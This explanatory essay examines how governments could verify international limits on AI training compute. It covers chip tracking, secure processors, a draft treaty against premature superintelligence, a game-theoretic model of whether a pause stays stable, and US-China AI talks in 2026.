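A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key. This would disclose only the chip's approximate position, and no inspector would have to enter the building. However, it would be difficult to protect the key from a state that holds the chip.

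A more ambitious design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the job the operator declared and report only whether they match. It could also control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could add such processors to existing chips in one to three years. New chips with stronger security would take two to five years, including the time to replace enough of the old ones. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Researchers still had not settled the details of how to monitor chips reliably by then.

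The table summarises what each mechanism could do.

| Mechanism | What it shows | How ready it is | What it reveals about legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips each owner has declared, and where | Under a year | Size and location of data centres |
| Inspections and cameras | That declared chips are present and stay there | Ready, if governments allow access | Layout and staff, but no code |
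| Running logged jobs again | That the chips did the declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, unless that data centre protects them |
| Power measurement | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Meters exist, but they can't reliably tell jobs apart | Little, unless inspectors also see code |
| Network limits | That a group of chips can't efficiently join a large training run | Close, with minor changes to equipment | Very little, but some services may not fit |
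| Location reports | Roughly where a chip is | At least two years for secure new chips | Approximate location |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Whether a job matches its declaration | One to three years | Almost nothing, if the design works |

People can verify some things that equipment can't. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying many kinds of claims, including those about how a company develops its models.

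### What has to start before an agreement

Governments could leave some of this work until they want an agreement, because they could set up a registry or train inspectors fairly quickly. Scher and Thiergart list six projects that have to begin much earlier:

1. Secure processors and tamper-proof cases for chips.
2. A data centre that rivals both trust. This may take years of joint work, because each side has to be confident that nobody in the supply chain has tampered with the hardware.
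3. A record of the AI chips that already exist, preferably with the chips gathered in fewer places.
4. Tracking of the chip supply chain, so that nobody can make AI chips in secret.
5. Chips that can run a model but can't practically train one. These would take at least two years to develop, and they may turn out to be impossible.
6. Security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights, which could take many years.

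Delay harms some of these projects more than others. If engineers start on secure processors a year late, they finish about a year late. But if a company sells AI chips without a record, somebody may have to find them later, and nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. Stolen copies matter for verification because inspectors need to know about every copy of a model to monitor how people use it.

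None of these projects commits a government to a limit, so someone who favours advancing first could support most of them as a precaution. But stricter tracking burdens chip owners now, for an agreement that may never come. Gathering chips in fewer places also makes it easier for a government to control who uses them, which some people will consider a danger in itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that many of the mechanisms would also help governments enforce domestic rules, so the work could be worthwhile even without a treaty.

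### Verifying that developers follow a safety case

Limiting training compute is an indirect way to prevent dangerous AI. Scher and Thiergart think an international agreement that all frontier development must follow a safety case would be more ambitious and reduce risk more. An international body might have to approve each safety case. They focus on compute because they think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to work out such an agreement.

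To verify that a rival is keeping to a limit, inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the developer trained or deployed. A protected area on a chip could show that the code and weights match those of the tested model without disclosing either. Inspectors would also have to know about every running copy of the model, because a safeguard has no effect on copies that lack it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a few data centres and monitoring those centres closely.

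Somebody would still have to judge whether the safety case is sound, and better cameras and chips don't help with that. Rivals would have to agree on what counts as good evidence, and even researchers within a single country have not agreed on that.

### Chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verification of a compute limit into three tasks: making sure monitored chips don't break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They ask which task becomes unmanageable first as dangerous training requires fewer chips. The number of chips required is likely to fall, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this compute falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100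 in two years and about 120 in four.

As a violation requires fewer chips, finding undeclared chips becomes unmanageable first, because a small data centre looks like many other buildings. Monitored chips don't become much harder to watch, since they are in known buildings, and inspectors can have the power cut off as a last resort. New chips pass through a few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines they require.

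Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody tried to conceal the sites, outsiders could find most of those with computing power equal to about 10,000 or more H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Smaller sites are much harder to find. They caution that the figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. An agreement would have to start with that uncertainty. If every new chip were monitored, the missing ones would matter less as they wore out, though better algorithms would make each one more useful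 in the meantime.

Their analysis covers only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's domestic policing or what would happen after one caught the other violating the limit. The response to a violation matters because a country that expects none has little reason to fear detection.

### A draft agreement against premature superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They present it as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence had called for a month earlier. They expect the prohibition to last until developers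 can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. They would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, pressure those that refused to join, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

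Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous, and because models trained at any given scale keep improving. Koopmanschap and Barten examined three other proposals with a numerical ban, which set the limit 10 to 1,000 times higher.

Better algorithms would gradually make any fixed limit ineffective, so the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or endangers verification. This ban may be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to learn what researchers are working on. Many scientists would also object to a government deciding which ideas they may pursue.

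Under the proposed rule, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders searching for buildings can reliably find only sites hundreds of times larger, so enforcement would have to depend on sales records, tracking of new chips and people who report violations.

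If inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the treaty also requires the operator to switch them off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off. This rule makes an early agreement much easier to verify, because inspectors already know how to find out whether a machine has power. Two sufficiently alarmed governments could start before most of the new technology exists, if they were willing to lose the useful work the chips were doing.

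As verification improved, operators could switch more chips back on. For declared chips, the research therefore mainly affects how much useful AI an agreement would allow, which in turn affects how willing governments are to sign. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect better methods to make adoption more likely. But a switch-off rule does nothing about chips that inspectors haven't found.

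Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They argue that racing towards superintelligence is worse. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and propose to build up to it in stages.

### Why a pause may get harder to keep

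Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that an agreement to pause can become harder to sustain even while both countries comply. This preprint, by the economist who devised the risk-ceiling model, uses much of the same hypothetical scenario.

One country leads and the other follows six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. If both stop, the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips, so the later in the pause a follower secretly restarts, the more compute it has to close the gap.

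In a simplified version of the model, the follower catches up with a halted leader in

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months. Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how much faster the follower initially progresses by copying than by its own research. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time imply that u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.13. Compute again doubles every six months, and four times the compute makes research twice as fast. After a year, the follower's own research would therefore go twice as fast, u would fall to about 2, and catching up would take about 8.2 months. After two years it would take 5.1. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

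The leader has to discover a secret restart and respond within that time. To work out how much monitoring would deter a restart, Gan assigns a value to each outcome, the same for both countries. A country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance if the other side doesn't respond in time. The calculation has four steps.

1. A country that the other catches in time ends up in a race. If the chance of this is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. Complying is at least as good once p reaches 32 per cent.
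2. If monitoring would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovery within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). It reaches 32 per cent when m × w is 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
4. The leader therefore needs at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, in which to discover the programme. With less time, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

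The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, after which cooperation is no longer worthwhile. The table shows how this timing changes with other inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
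| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

Equal safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and lets both countries spend more on monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the example ends at month 31.8 because the planned 36-month pause is due to finish before a cheating follower could catch up. Research that made monitoring cheaper could therefore extend an agreement by a year or more, or make one possible between nearly equal countries.

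The model also shows why a country might not want to restrain itself alone. If only the leader adopts a monthly risk ceiling, the world's chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower catches up when the AI systems are most dangerous. If both countries pause for two years, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. But these figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing its AI can somehow end the danger from the other's. Without that assumption, the chance is 99 per cent in a race and 79 per cent with the two-year pause.

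A 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time would reassure few governments. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance would need m to be about 0.19 at the start of the pause. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. So in this example, neither country would pay for the level of assurance that a cautious defence ministry would probably demand.

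The dates are only illustrative. Gan chose the values of the outcomes without evidence and assumed that monitors never raise false alarms. The game fixes the leader's own window for cheating at 12 months. It also counts a follower that overtakes the paused leader as the winner, although in the simulation the leader restarts and still finishes first. The risks in the game are milder than those in the scenario behind the rest of the model. With that scenario's risks, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because before month 6.1 a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation.

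The conclusion that time runs out depends mainly on compute continuing to grow. If an agreement also stopped countries from adding chips, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would track new chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the treaty's measures. A pause of several years would probably need measures like these. Even then, better algorithms could shorten the catch-up time unless the ban on research held.

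### When transparency threatens security

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because revealing enough to prove compliance may make a country less secure. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government, as it had suspected.

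An inspector who confirms that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn how to sabotage the building or how a rival's best model works. The problem is worse if the same chips are also used for military work. Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because doing so could make verification much harder.

This objection is strongest against the methods available now. Countries could begin inspections at once, but inspections require the most access. Secure processors would disclose much less, but they need years of development. Network limits are a partial exception, since they require inspectors on site but no access to code. Research on methods that disclose less could therefore make an agreement acceptable to a government that would refuse one today. That government would also have to trust that its rival hadn't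 tampered with the processors.

Countries can also start with a limit they can check with little access. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. They did not accept extensive inspections on each other's territory until 1987. A first agreement on AI might cover only the largest data centres, which satellites can find. It would be useful only while dangerous training still needed centres that large.

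### Talks between the United States and China

At the start of December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but not to limit its development. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not imply that the two governments are negotiating over the systems that Scher and colleagues want to prohibit.

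Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the dialogue's aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they would have a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

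Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology.

Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says that the Chinese foreign ministry's account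 contained no specific limits on military systems, and that Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Human control would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because an outside observer can't easily tell whether an officer considered a decision carefully or just approved the machine's recommendation.

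Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A binding limit seemed unlikely, since Trump had said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The more modest plans could still prepare for one. If the two countries exchange testing methods, their experts may learn what evidence each would accept about a model's safety. An incident channel needs almost no verification to be useful.

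American chip restrictions may make a future agreement easier or harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart say export controls make verification easier by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, but they also warn that stricter controls could speed up China's own chip production. According to TechRadar, Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track most new chips by watching a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries friendly to the United States. They would also need access to Chinese factories, which only an agreement with China could provide.
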